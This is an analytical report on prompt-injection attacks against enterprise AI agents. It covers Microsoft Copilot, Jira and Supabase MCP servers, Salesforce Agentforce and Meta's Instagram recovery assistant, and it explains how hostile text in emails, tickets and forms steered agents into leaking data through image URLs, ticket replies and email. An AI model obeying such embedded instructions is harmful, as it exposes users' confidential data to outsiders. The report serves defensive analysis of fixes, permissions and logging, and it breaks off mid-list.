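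### What Microsoft closed and what stayed open

The table compares the three attacks on the business product.

| Attack | How the text arrived | What the employee did | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Used Copilot normally | Image address, fetched through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link | Clicked once | Image address, fetched through Bing | June 2026 |
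| ReLeak, images | Email | Used Copilot normally | Image address, fetched through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, documents | Email | Used Copilot normally | Address in a generated file, opened by Microsoft's background software | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Used Copilot normally | Program running in the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

Microsoft applied the EchoLeak and SearchLeak fixes on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It wasn't especially quick, taking about four months to fully fix EchoLeak after it was reported. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took between four weeks and three and a half months to fix each.

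Four of the five routes went through a Microsoft service that fetched an address for the attacker. After SearchLeak, Taler advised companies to check their lists of trusted sites for any service that does this. Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak evidently didn't cover every such route, because Cato's researchers were still getting data out through Bing that summer. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't specify which Bing feature they used, so it may have been a different one. Either way, a general ban on sending Copilot's image addresses through Bing would have blocked both attacks.

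The earlier stages changed less. Microsoft had improved the defences since EchoLeak, but in late 2026 an outsider's email could still enter the same input as confidential documents, get past the classifier and influence what Copilot did with the employee's permissions.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, an article that SoylentNews reposted, argues that this is to be expected because Microsoft and its competitors cannot fix the underlying weakness and instead add improvised safeguards around the model to limit the consequences.

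That argument is fairer to Microsoft than a complaint about slow patching, because other companies have the same problem. The Hacker News' article on Reprompt also describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT's connections to other apps. The attack gave ChatGPT a list of prepared web addresses, one for each letter or digit, and leaked data one character at a time by having it choose among them, so forbidding ChatGPT to write new addresses would not have prevented the leak.

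Still, Microsoft chose what to connect to the model. The company cannot yet guarantee that Copilot will ignore a hostile email, but it can decide whether outside mail and confidential files go into the same input, and whether Copilot's answers may load images from the web. Restricting these would make Copilot somewhat less convenient, but plain-text answers would be enough for most questions about a mailbox.

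Microsoft's main public assurance is that Copilot reaches only data the user already has permission to see. This restriction stops one employee from using Copilot to read another's private files, but it doesn't protect against an outsider who steers an employee's Copilot. All of the searches in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak stayed within the victim's permissions.

### Severity ratings

Security staff rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) lists EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical). Microsoft gave ReLeak's sandbox flaw a score of 8.6 (high). The other two ReLeak flaws had reserved catalogue numbers but no public records when Infosecurity Magazine reported on them in December.

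SearchLeak's severity ratings differ. Microsoft labelled it critical under its own system but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports. The two scores may differ because of how they treat the victim's click. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that exposes data over the internet can score 7.5 if it requires no action from the victim and 6.5 if it does.

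These scores are of limited use for comparing deployments because they measure how bad a flaw could be in general. A company's actual loss depends on what its employees can open and whether anyone attacks it.

### Are internal assistants the most dangerous deployment?

A successful attack could reach anything the employee could open, which for a finance director might include unpublished results and takeover plans. The attacker needed only the employee's email address. The zero-click attacks did not require the employee to click a link or approve a request, so staff training would have done very little to prevent them.

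An assistant that can only read data may still leak a password-reset link or sign-in code, which an attacker can use to take over another account and make changes there.

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak have no known victims. Microsoft reported no evidence of attacks using EchoLeak, and WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks using SearchLeak by the time Varonis disclosed it. Cato said it wasn't aware of any customers affected by ReLeak. Researchers demonstrated all three and told Microsoft before making them public.

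These statements are reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attack. EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to mention it, and the stolen data left through Microsoft's own services, so a victim's company would have seen little unusual. Microsoft could check more easily because the traffic crossed its servers. Its statement about EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than Cato's about ReLeak, which covers only what Cato knew.

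The difficulty of these attacks probably also deterred criminals. EchoLeak took specialists months and needed a separate trick for every safeguard, while a criminal can send an ordinary phishing email in minutes. That gap may narrow, because Cato used AI agents to find ReLeak, which suggests that finding such flaws now takes less effort, though the researchers already knew Copilot well.

It is also unclear how often the attacks would have worked, since neither Taler nor Reddy and Gujral give a success rate. A demonstration needs to succeed only once, in an account the researchers have set up, whereas a real attacker has to guess what the employee will ask Copilot and hope that Copilot retrieves the email and the model then follows every step. This uncertainty matters less for SearchLeak, where the link itself starts the search.

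The researchers' employers benefit from making the danger sound large. Varonis and Cato sell security products, as Aim did. Taler's article calls Copilot a "weapon" in its title and predicts that flaws like SearchLeak will become the backbone of attacks on businesses. Microsoft confirmed the flaws by assigning them catalogue numbers and fixing them, so there is little reason to doubt they existed, but the predictions deserve more scepticism.

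On this evidence, one attack on an internal assistant like Copilot can expose far more data than an attack on a public chatbot that can access only product pages. Calling internal assistants the most dangerous deployment would require evidence of actual harm, and so far the public record contains only demonstrations.

### Over-shared files

The damage from a hijacked assistant depends on what the employee can open, and many employees can open more than their employers realise. Someone shares a folder with the whole company for one project and never changes it back, or creates a public link for a colleague who is in a hurry. Microsoft's guidance on Copilot lists the common causes of this excess access, including sharing links, folders that no longer follow the permissions of the site they belong to, and a built-in group containing everyone in the organisation except external users.

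Before assistants, overly broad permissions often did little harm because nobody found the files. An early report on Slashdot describes IT departments that had set their human resources software to "allow all" instead of choosing who should have access. Some of those companies then installed Copilot and found that ordinary employees could use it to read an executive's inbox or sensitive personnel files.

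Copilot can expose confidential information without prompt injection when it draws on files that employees already had permission to open. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* discusses a fictional TikTok sketch in which a woman asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns that she is about to lose her job. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told Fortune that his industry had seen many real cases of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees. He said companies used to rely on curious people giving up, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

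Over-sharing makes an injection worse because the attacker can get more data through each employee, and can get the same data through more employees. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people in a company of 5,000 need access to the salary files. If only those 20 have access, an attacker has to reach one of them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, emailing all 20 gives about an 18% chance of getting the files. If the folder is open to the whole company, the attacker can email anyone without finding out who handles salaries, and 300 emails raise the chance to about 95%. The actual gain would be smaller, because a mass mailing is easier to detect.

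Estimates of how common over-sharing is come mostly from companies that sell products to prevent it. Bastion's *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails* cites Concentric AI, a data security company, whose analysis of 550 million records found that organisations over-shared 16% of their business-critical data, an average of 802,000 files each. Both figures depend on how Concentric AI defined "business-critical" and "over-shared". It is plausible that over-sharing is common, but the figures are too uncertain to estimate a particular company's losses.

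Microsoft offers administrators an organisation-wide permissions report and a way to ask site owners to review who has access. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* notes that many small IT teams had treated this cleanup as a job they could finish after installing Copilot. SearchLeak was a good reason to do it beforehand, because an assistant cannot leak a file that its user has no permission to open, even if it follows malicious instructions in an email.

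Companies can also label messages as confidential and set rules to keep Copilot from using them. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that this protection failed in early 2026 without any attacker, when a bug let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential despite the rules. The bug affected messages in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so it didn't in itself show anyone another user's mail. But while it lasted, companies relying on the labels to limit the damage from an injection had less protection than they thought.

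Bargury considers it hopeless to keep every sensitive file away from an agent, and recommends detecting misuse and reacting quickly. His company, Zenity, sells detection, which comes too late for a file that has already left. He is right that no clean-up will be complete, but a company can still fix the worst cases first, such as salary folders open to all staff. Each fix reduces what another attack like EchoLeak could steal.

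## Support tickets and web forms read by staff agents

When a customer opens a support ticket or a website visitor fills in a sales enquiry, the company's software saves the text as an ordinary record. Later, perhaps after several days, an employee asks an AI agent to summarise the ticket or answer the enquiry. The agent reads the stranger's text with the employee's permissions, so hostile instructions in it can work much as they did in the emails to Copilot users.

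In some ways a ticket suits an attacker better than an email. EchoLeak worked only if Copilot happened to retrieve the attacker's email, but support staff have to deal with every ticket. Customers can also usually read replies to their own tickets, so an attacker who gets an agent to post private data in a reply doesn't need an outgoing email or image to collect it.

### Cato's Jira ticket

Jira Service Management is helpdesk software from Atlassian. Customers submit tickets through a web portal, and support engineers handle them internally. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, Atlassian released a server in May 2025 that connects AI models to its products using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to other software. A model can use the server to summarise tickets, write replies and create or edit records.

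The following month, researchers at Cato Networks attacked this arrangement (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*). They submitted a ticket containing hostile instructions as an outside customer. A support engineer then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, connected through the new server, to help with the ticket. Claude followed the instructions, collected the details of other tickets and posted them as a reply to the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them through the customer portal.

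The portal would have blocked a customer who requested those tickets directly, but Claude worked with the permissions of the engineer, who could read them and post replies. Willison's own *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* quotes Atlassian's promise that the server keeps data secure and within permissions. Like Microsoft's assurance about Copilot, that promise offers no protection when an outsider is steering the model.

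Waizel and colleagues found many other companies' service portals with a single Google search, so an attacker could easily find places to submit a ticket. The search doesn't show how many of those companies had connected an AI agent to their tickets.

They also describe a longer attack that they didn't carry out. Someone who has broken into a business partner's email account files a feature request containing hostile instructions. When a product manager uses an AI tool to answer it, the tool comments on every open ticket with a link to a page made to look like an internal research document. A tester clicks the link, and malware infects the tester's computer. The mass commenting is plausible, since a model that can reply to one ticket can probably comment on many. The infection is less plausible, because opening a web page doesn't normally install anything without a browser flaw or a further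 mistake by the user.

Atlassian has no known public reply to the report, and Waizel and colleagues don't mention a fix. They describe the problem as a pattern that could affect any vendor. They suggest blocking or flagging an AI tool's requests to create, add or edit anything, a rule that Cato's own security product can enforce. Blocking these requests would have kept the stolen details out of the attacker's ticket, but it would also have disabled automatic replies, one of the features Atlassian was offering. Flagging them would have preserved that feature, but the attacker might have read the reply before anyone responded to the alert.

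### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase provides databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets an AI assistant query and change them. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on this server using a mock customer support system. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's report.

The mock system kept customers' messages in the same database as a table of integration tokens, which programs use like passwords to get into other services. A developer asked Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contained instructions to read the token table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Cursor's agent could do both, and the attacker could then read the tokens in the ticket.

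The database had row-level security, rules that determine which rows each user can see. Under those rules, customers couldn't see the tokens. But Cursor was using an administrative role called service_role, which bypasses them.

In September 2025, Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* that MCP doesn't "bypass" row-level security, but conceded that the server can run with higher privileges and did so in this case. The correction is technically fair, but it wouldn't help a developer whose tokens had leaked. The check passed because the program had permission, as with Hardy's compiler.

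The company first disputed the set-up, arguing that a security team would never approve connecting an AI agent to live customer data in this way. It then accepted that many of its users have no security team. They are "vibe coders", who have AI write the code for their apps, and they work directly on the live database.

Supabase had already tried to make the model more resistant to prompt injection. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to fool. It also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and the company concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

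Its documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, though not from reading them. The check is deterministic because the server runs queries as a database user without write permission.

As of July 2026, Supabase's read-only mode still depended on the connection address. Supabase recommends the mode, and its dashboard generates an address that turns it on and limits access to one project. A developer who enters the plain address instead gives the model write access to every project in the organisation. It would be safer if the plain address were read-only and developers had to request write access.

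Many developers now connect an agent like Cursor to their company's tickets. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security firm Zenity showed that a hostile Jira ticket could compromise Cursor (Snyk, 2025). A stranger's ticket is more dangerous when a developer's agent reads it than when a support engineer's does, because the developer's agent may also have access to source code and passwords.

### ForcedLeak

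Salesforce's software stores companies' records of their customers and leads (prospective customers). Its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with these records. The Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website and turns each submission into a lead. In July 2025, the security firm Noma found that a submission could make Agentforce leak other leads' details. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak and gave it a CVSS score of 9.4 (The Hacker News, 2025).

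*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's account of how an attack on Agentforce worked. The researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. Its answer, "Orange", showed that it would handle requests unrelated to sales. They then looked for a form field that could hold their instructions. The name, company and email fields each allowed 40 or 80 characters, but the description field allowed 42,000. Shortening that field would have helped less than one might expect, since the attack on Lenovo's Lena needed only about 400 characters.

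The submission was a list of questions, one of which asked for the other leads' email addresses. Nothing happened until an employee dealt with the lead. The researchers also played the employee, asking Agentforce to check the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the answers. Agentforce looked up the other leads' email addresses and put them into the URL of an image.

The employee's request helped the attacker because it told the agent to answer a stranger's questions. Noma calls the wording realistic, and salespeople may well ask for this kind of help. But Noma's researchers had refined the request for the test, and they give no success rate for it or for a plainer request, such as one to summarise the lead.

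Someone who fills in a sales form has no ticket in which to read the agent's reply, so ForcedLeak had to use the image to get the data out. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked an image from an outsider's server, but one of the domains on its list of trusted sites had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser then treated Noma's server as a trusted Salesforce site and sent it the addresses.

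The policy reproduced in Noma's report allowed images from the expired domain and from any address under Amazon's main cloud-hosting domain, where anyone can rent space. Noma presents the expired domain as essential to the attack and doesn't report trying an Amazon address, but one would probably have worked too. Salesforce recovered the expired domain, but that alone would not have closed the route.

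Salesforce's broader fix took effect on 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report. It stopped Agentforce from sending output to web addresses that weren't on a company's list of trusted sites. Administrators had to add any external sites their agents needed (TechNadu, *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*). *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) includes a statement in which Salesforce confirms the patches and calls prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

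Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record other changes from August 2025, which the company presents as general protection against prompt injection without naming ForcedLeak. Agentforce had to ask a person to confirm certain actions, including commenting on a support case, changing a customer's contact details and resetting a password. Confirmation before a comment would stop an attack like Cato's if the employee read the comment before approving it. The change would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because loading an image didn't require confirmation. Companies also had to set up confirmation for any actions they had built themselves.

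### PipeLeak, 2026

Seven months later, in April 2026, CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported on PipeLeak, another attack on Agentforce through the same lead form, found and named by the firm Capsule Security. Again, a stranger put instructions in the form and the agent followed them. This time the lead data was sent out by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026).

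Restricting web addresses does little against an agent that can send email, and sending email wasn't among the actions Salesforce named in August 2025. Claw Times reports that Salesforce responded to PipeLeak by requiring confirmation for email actions by default. The company also said it had "remediated the specific scenario described". That cautious wording is accurate if attackers can still get instructions to the agent through the form.

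Capsule found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Text entered in a SharePoint form could make an agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. Microsoft patched the flaw (CVE-2026-21520) in January 2026. Claw Times, a second-hand source on Capsule's work, adds that the patch didn't fully prevent data from leaking.

### Why the logs look normal

Security staff often catch intruders by looking for a login from an unfamiliar country or an account that opens files its owner has never needed. In these attacks, only the employee logs in to the internal system, from the usual computer and with the right password, and the agent works within the employee's access. A second login step, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, does not stop the attack because the real employee completes it.

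An ordinary audit log of Cato's attack would show a support engineer reading some tickets and replying to one. A log of the Salesforce attack would show a salesperson looking up leads, which is routine work. In the Supabase attack, the queries ran under service_role, so a log that recorded only the database role wouldn't identify the developer, let alone the customer who wrote the instructions.

Such logs record which account took each action, but not which text in the model's input led to it. A log that also kept the model's input alongside its tool calls would let an investigator find the hostile ticket next to the searches that followed. Supabase advises developers to log every query that passes through its server. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, lists a similar measure among the defences for a technique used in the Jira case.

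These logs mainly help after an attack. To catch one in progress, a company would need to look for unusual behaviour by an authorised account, such as an engineer's account reading 200 tickets in ten seconds and copying them into a customer's ticket. An attacker who takes one valuable record would be much harder to spot.

Some evidence survives outside the logs. After the Jira and Supabase attacks, the ticket contained both the hostile instructions and the stolen data. ForcedLeak left its instructions in the lead's description, so Noma advised Salesforce customers to search their existing leads for suspicious text.

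### No known victims

Security companies carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations, and no public report describes a criminal using one. PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI*, a copy of MITRE's case study on the Jira attack, classifies the attack as an exercise. Cato Networks (2026) still called it a proof of concept in March of that year. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. Neither Noma's report on ForcedLeak nor Salesforce's statement about it mentions any victims.

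Some descriptions of these flaws can be mistaken for reports of real attacks. Varonis called ForcedLeak "not theoretical" and "actively exploitable", which a hurried reader could take to mean that criminals were exploiting it. The title of the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) suggests that PipeLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw caused real leaks, but the AI-generated summary describes only Capsule's discovery of the two flaws. Salesforce did report a real security incident in August 2025, involving a connected app called Drift, but it didn't link that incident to prompt injection in its advisories.

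As with the Copilot attacks, victims might not have noticed, but the lack of known cases is still some evidence that such attacks are rare. A thief who sold the data or demanded a ransom would probably have attracted attention, even if nobody had spotted the attack in the logs.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Each attack needed all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, hostile text and a way to send that data out. The table shows how removing one part would have changed the outcome.

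| Attack | Agent limited to the record it is handling | Read-only connection | Separate model for outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jira | Could leak only the attacker's own ticket | Could collect other tickets but not post them | The model reading the ticket couldn't open others |
| Supabase | Couldn't read the tokens | Could read the tokens but not add them to the ticket | The model reading the ticket couldn't query the database |
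| ForcedLeak | Could leak only the attacker's own details | No effect, because the data left in an image address | The model reading the form couldn't look up other leads |

Limiting the agent to one record would have stopped all three attacks. When an employee opens a ticket, ordinary code can note its number and block the agent's requests for any other. But engineers often solve a problem by finding an earlier ticket about the same thing, and the agent could no longer do that for them. A company could instead let it search a collection of solved problems from which staff have removed customers' details.

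MITRE advises, in PromptRiskDB's copy, that an agent's tools inherit access controls from the user or from the agent itself. Inheriting the user's controls wouldn't have stopped Cato's attack, because Claude already had exactly the engineer's permissions. An agent that handles strangers' text should have fewer permissions than the employee who uses it.

A read-only connection is easier to set up and would have stopped the Jira and Supabase attacks as the researchers performed them. But Supabase still considers prompt injection its main concern in read-only mode, and Willison also warns of an "enormous risk". A read-only agent can still put private data into its answer, and if the employee has also connected it to email or the web, the data can leak through those connections.

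Supabase's firmest advice is never to connect an agent to live customer data. Developers building an app can usually use test data instead, and doing so would have made the attack on Cursor harmless. A support team can't follow this advice, because its agent has to read customers' actual tickets.

A support team could have one model read the tickets and another query the database, with ordinary code between them to enforce rules. A commenter proposed this in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), an online discussion of the attack, and pointed out that Cursor can't work this way because it puts everything into one model's input. Supabase recommends a more developed version of this design, called CaMeL, to companies that run the whole system themselves.

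The separation fails if the first model can pass free text to the second, since a summary of a hostile ticket may repeat the ticket's instructions. The code between them should therefore accept only limited answers, such as a product name from a fixed list or an urgency from one to five. The first model can still draft a reply for the employee to check, because it can't see other customers' records and so can't include them.

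## Helpdesk agents that reset credentials: the Instagram account takeovers of 2026

Meta's AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram talks directly to strangers, whereas the attacks on support tickets and web forms required an employee to ask the agent to deal with the stranger's text. Meta released the assistant in March to resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, it could reset passwords.

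Within about a month, thieves were using Meta's AI-assisted recovery system to take over Instagram accounts. This attack had real victims, probably thousands, whereas the attacks on Copilot, Jira and Agentforce were demonstrations by security companies.

### How the takeovers worked

Meta explained the incident in letters to state attorneys general. Its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), calls the system High Touch Support and describes it as a tool for people locked out of their accounts. The letter doesn't explain how the tool relates to the assistant Meta launched in March, but press reports treat the two as the same.

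A stranger asked the tool for help with someone else's account and gave a new email address. The system should have rejected the request because the address didn't match the one on the account, but it sent the stranger a password reset link. The stranger could then choose a new password, and could log in if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

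The hackers' video shows a slightly different version of the attack. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attacker who appears to be connecting from near the owner's home, starts an ordinary password reset and opens the support chat. The attacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account, and the assistant sends a one-time code to that address. The request quoted by 404 Media is a few plain sentences containing a username and an email address.

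The hackers faked their location because Meta's systems apparently treated a request from a familiar location as more likely to be genuine. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) notes that Meta had advertised its ability to recognise familiar devices and locations. A familiar location is weak proof of identity, since many people's home towns are public and anyone can rent a connection that appears to come from another city. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) adds that when extra security checks appeared, attackers apparently passed them with fake videos made from the owner's Instagram pictures, though Meta's letter doesn't mention this.

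The victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Most reports also list the dormant Obama White House account. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the hack of that account but denied that it involved this method.

Many of the thieves wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total.

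### How many accounts, and for how long

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May.

SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that Meta counted users if someone had reset their password through the tool, they didn't have two-factor authentication, and an intruder had probably entered the account. Some of these "intruders" may have been the rightful owners, so Meta calls its Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) also calls the total an upper bound. Whittaker (2026), however, wrote in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, which suggests a lower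 bound.

The figure is an upper bound only if two-factor authentication stopped every takeover and Meta has the right starting date. Reports conflict on both points.

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* claimed that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication. Engadget issued a correction on 10 June saying that accounts with this protection had received password resets but had not been taken over. This matches Meta's explanation that an attacker could get a new password for such an account but still couldn't log in. The hackers who released the video also said that their method failed against protected accounts, which is good evidence because they had reason to exaggerate their success. The Decoder may have confused resetting a password with getting into the account.

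The starting date is less certain. Sims reports in *Hackers tricked Meta's AI chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts, including Obama's* that 404 Media found Telegram chat logs showing hackers exploiting the assistant since its launch in March. Engadget, summarizing the same reporting, says only that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. Meta can search its own records, but it hasn't published how it arrived at its starting date of 17 April. If thieves took accounts in March, Meta's total may omit those victims.

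It is also unclear when the takeovers stopped. Meta disabled the tool on 31 May and announced the next day that it had fixed the problem. On 2 June, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier without noticing, or run into the security checks that Meta had just added. The people selling stolen usernames also had a reason to claim that they could still get more.

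An intruder could have read the owner's private messages, seen their date of birth and contact details, and reached any linked accounts. Meta told Nebraska that it didn't know what information, if any, the intruders had accessed.

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty system had generated. It then required a security check on all potentially affected accounts before anyone could use them, and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the email address check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

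Meta could have discovered the problem much sooner. According to the company, the tool was never supposed to send a reset link to an address that wasn't on the account. An automatic check of each link's destination against the addresses on file would have raised an alarm at the first theft.

### Was this prompt injection?

Meta blames an ordinary software bug, which would amount to a missing permission check. It wrote in its letter that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that a fault in a separate code path meant the system didn't check whether the email address belonged to the account.

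This would explain why such plain requests worked. If the code was supposed to enforce the rule and didn't, the attackers didn't need to persuade the model to break it. Even a model that fully resisted prompt injection would then have made no difference, because locked-out customers also ask for reset links.

Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports a different view from security experts, who called this kind of attack prompt injection. If so, the attackers persuaded the model to skip an identity check it should have made, which would explain why they went through the chat after starting an ordinary reset. However, nobody has published evidence that the model was instructed to check identity, or that particular wording made it ignore such an instruction. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift, one of the experts Reuters quotes,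 described the fault as "privileged actions without privileged access controls", which is closer to Meta's explanation than to prompt injection.

Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", thought this case hardly qualified as an example. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a system that let the bot skip the whole account recovery process.

Malwarebytes calls the assistant a confused deputy, which fits if the assistant had permission to change accounts and the attacker didn't. The label doesn't explain why no check stopped the change. Meta's explanation could also be true, since one system can have both faults.

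Sending the same recovery request to Meta's servers without the chat would show whether the attackers needed the assistant's permissions. Outsiders can no longer run this test because Meta has removed the faulty code, but Meta could check using the old code and its records.

That test wouldn't show whether anyone had to fool the model. For that, Meta would need to publish more of its records.

| Evidence | If the code lacked a check | If attackers talked the model out of a check |
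|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Leave the address check to other software | Tell the model to verify the address or the person |
| Failed attempts | Wording makes little difference | The model refuses some requests and accepts reworded ones |
| What the model sent to the reset system | The customer's username and new address | A false statement that the customer had passed a check |

In its letter, Meta describes a reset link sent to the wrong address, while the hackers' video shows the assistant adding a new address to the account. These may be the same process. If they are separate functions, though, fixing the address check for reset links might not fix the function that adds a new address.

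A missing check is the best explanation on the public evidence. Meta has an interest in blaming a bug instead of its decision to automate account recovery, but a false statement to an attorney general would be legally risky, and the requests were simple, which supports Meta's explanation. Calling the incident prompt injection could lead other companies to buy filters for hostile wording, and those filters would probably have let these requests through.

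"Functioned as intended" is still a generous description. Meta intended the assistant to handle account recovery from start to finish, but released it without making sure strangers couldn't redirect a reset link. Testing it with someone else's username and a new email address would have revealed the fault.

Prompt injection may have played a larger part in a later attack. Malwarebytes cites a report from the blog TheCyberSecGuru that attackers were using a modified Instagram app to send the assistant hidden characters meant to manipulate it. Neither Malwarebytes nor Meta has confirmed that this worked.

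### Why the power to reset passwords is different

A shop's chatbot can ask customers to log in before it discusses their orders, but an account recovery agent serves people who can't log in. It has to deal with people whose identity hasn't been verified, and the real account owners among them may have lost the phone or email account they would have used to prove who they are.

This also makes the attack hard to recognise from the conversation. A hostile support ticket contains instructions that no normal customer would write, such as an order to copy a table of passwords. But a thief who asks for a reset can send the same message as the owner, so no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. The system has to check something outside the conversation, such as whether the person controls a mailbox that the owner registered years ago.

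A successful reset lets the thief read the owner's old messages and send new ones that the owner's friends or customers will trust. The thief may also get into the owner's other accounts, since many people use one account to log in to others. The new password locks the owner out, so a business may have to negotiate for the account it uses to reach its customers. Malwarebytes reports that hijackers have blackmailed such businesses.

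The owner may then have to use the same support system the thief used. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. But Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes.

To attempt a takeover, a thief needs only a username, which is public, and a few minutes in a chat window. If the account has two-factor authentication, the thief can try another. The Next Web notes that stealing a valuable username used to mean tricking the owner, breaking into their email or bribing someone at a phone company to redirect their text messages. Those methods all take more effort or money per account.

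Companies can't make account recovery very strict because every extra check locks out some honest people. Instagram already had a poor reputation for helping users who were locked out. TheCyberSecGuru, quoted by Krebs on Security, says recovering a valuable account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. Meta built the assistant partly to speed up recovery for owners, but it also let thieves into accounts faster.

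### Human help desks have the same weakness

The Next Web claims that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the email address. Many would, but a lawsuit over a 2023 attack suggests that some would not.

The bleach maker Clorox sued the IT services company Cognizant in a California court in July 2025. Cognizant ran the help desk that Clorox's employees phoned when they couldn't log in. According to Clorox's complaint, an intruder called in August 2023 pretending to be an employee, and the help desk gave out a new password without checking who was calling. Clorox alleges that the staff also reset the employee's second login factor, and that the intruder then did the same with the account of someone who worked in IT security. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million.

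These are allegations, not court findings, and Cognizant rejects the blame. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept.

If Clorox's account is correct, the basic failure was the same as at Meta. A stranger claimed to own the account, and nobody checked before issuing a new password. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, made this comparison in comments to Krebs on Security, saying that AI bots help as readily as human staff and are as easy to trick.

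Automation mainly adds volume. If thieves took all 20,225 accounts, they averaged about 450 a day. If a human agent needed ten minutes for each reset, that would be 75 hours of work a day, or ten people working full shifts on these resets alone. A large company could employ that many people, but some of them would probably notice the same odd request coming in all day and tell a manager.

A fault in software is also present everywhere the software is used. A caller who fools one employee may fail with the next, who is more careful or has heard about the trick, but a Telegram video about Meta's tool showed every viewer a method that worked on any unprotected account.

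The same uniformity makes repairs faster. Meta closed the known route on the day it discovered the attacks, while a company with a thousand call-centre workers has to retrain all of them and rely on them to remember the change. A computer can also apply a simple rule without getting tired or feeling sorry for a convincing caller. An automated help desk could therefore be safer than a human one if the rule is written into its code.

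### A safer way to reset a password

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets requirements for account recovery in SP 800-63B-4, its 2025 authentication guidelines. The requirements bind US federal agencies and are voluntary for other organisations. NIST accepts several kinds of proof: a recovery code the user saved earlier, a code sent to an address the service has already validated, help from a contact the user chose in advance, or a repeat of the identity check from when the user joined.

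None of these depends on how convincing the person sounds. A reset system could follow the guidelines and still have a chatbot at the front:

1. The model finds out what is wrong and which account the person means. It can ask the reset system to start a recovery for that username, but it has no way to supply an email address, phone number or statement that the person has passed a check.

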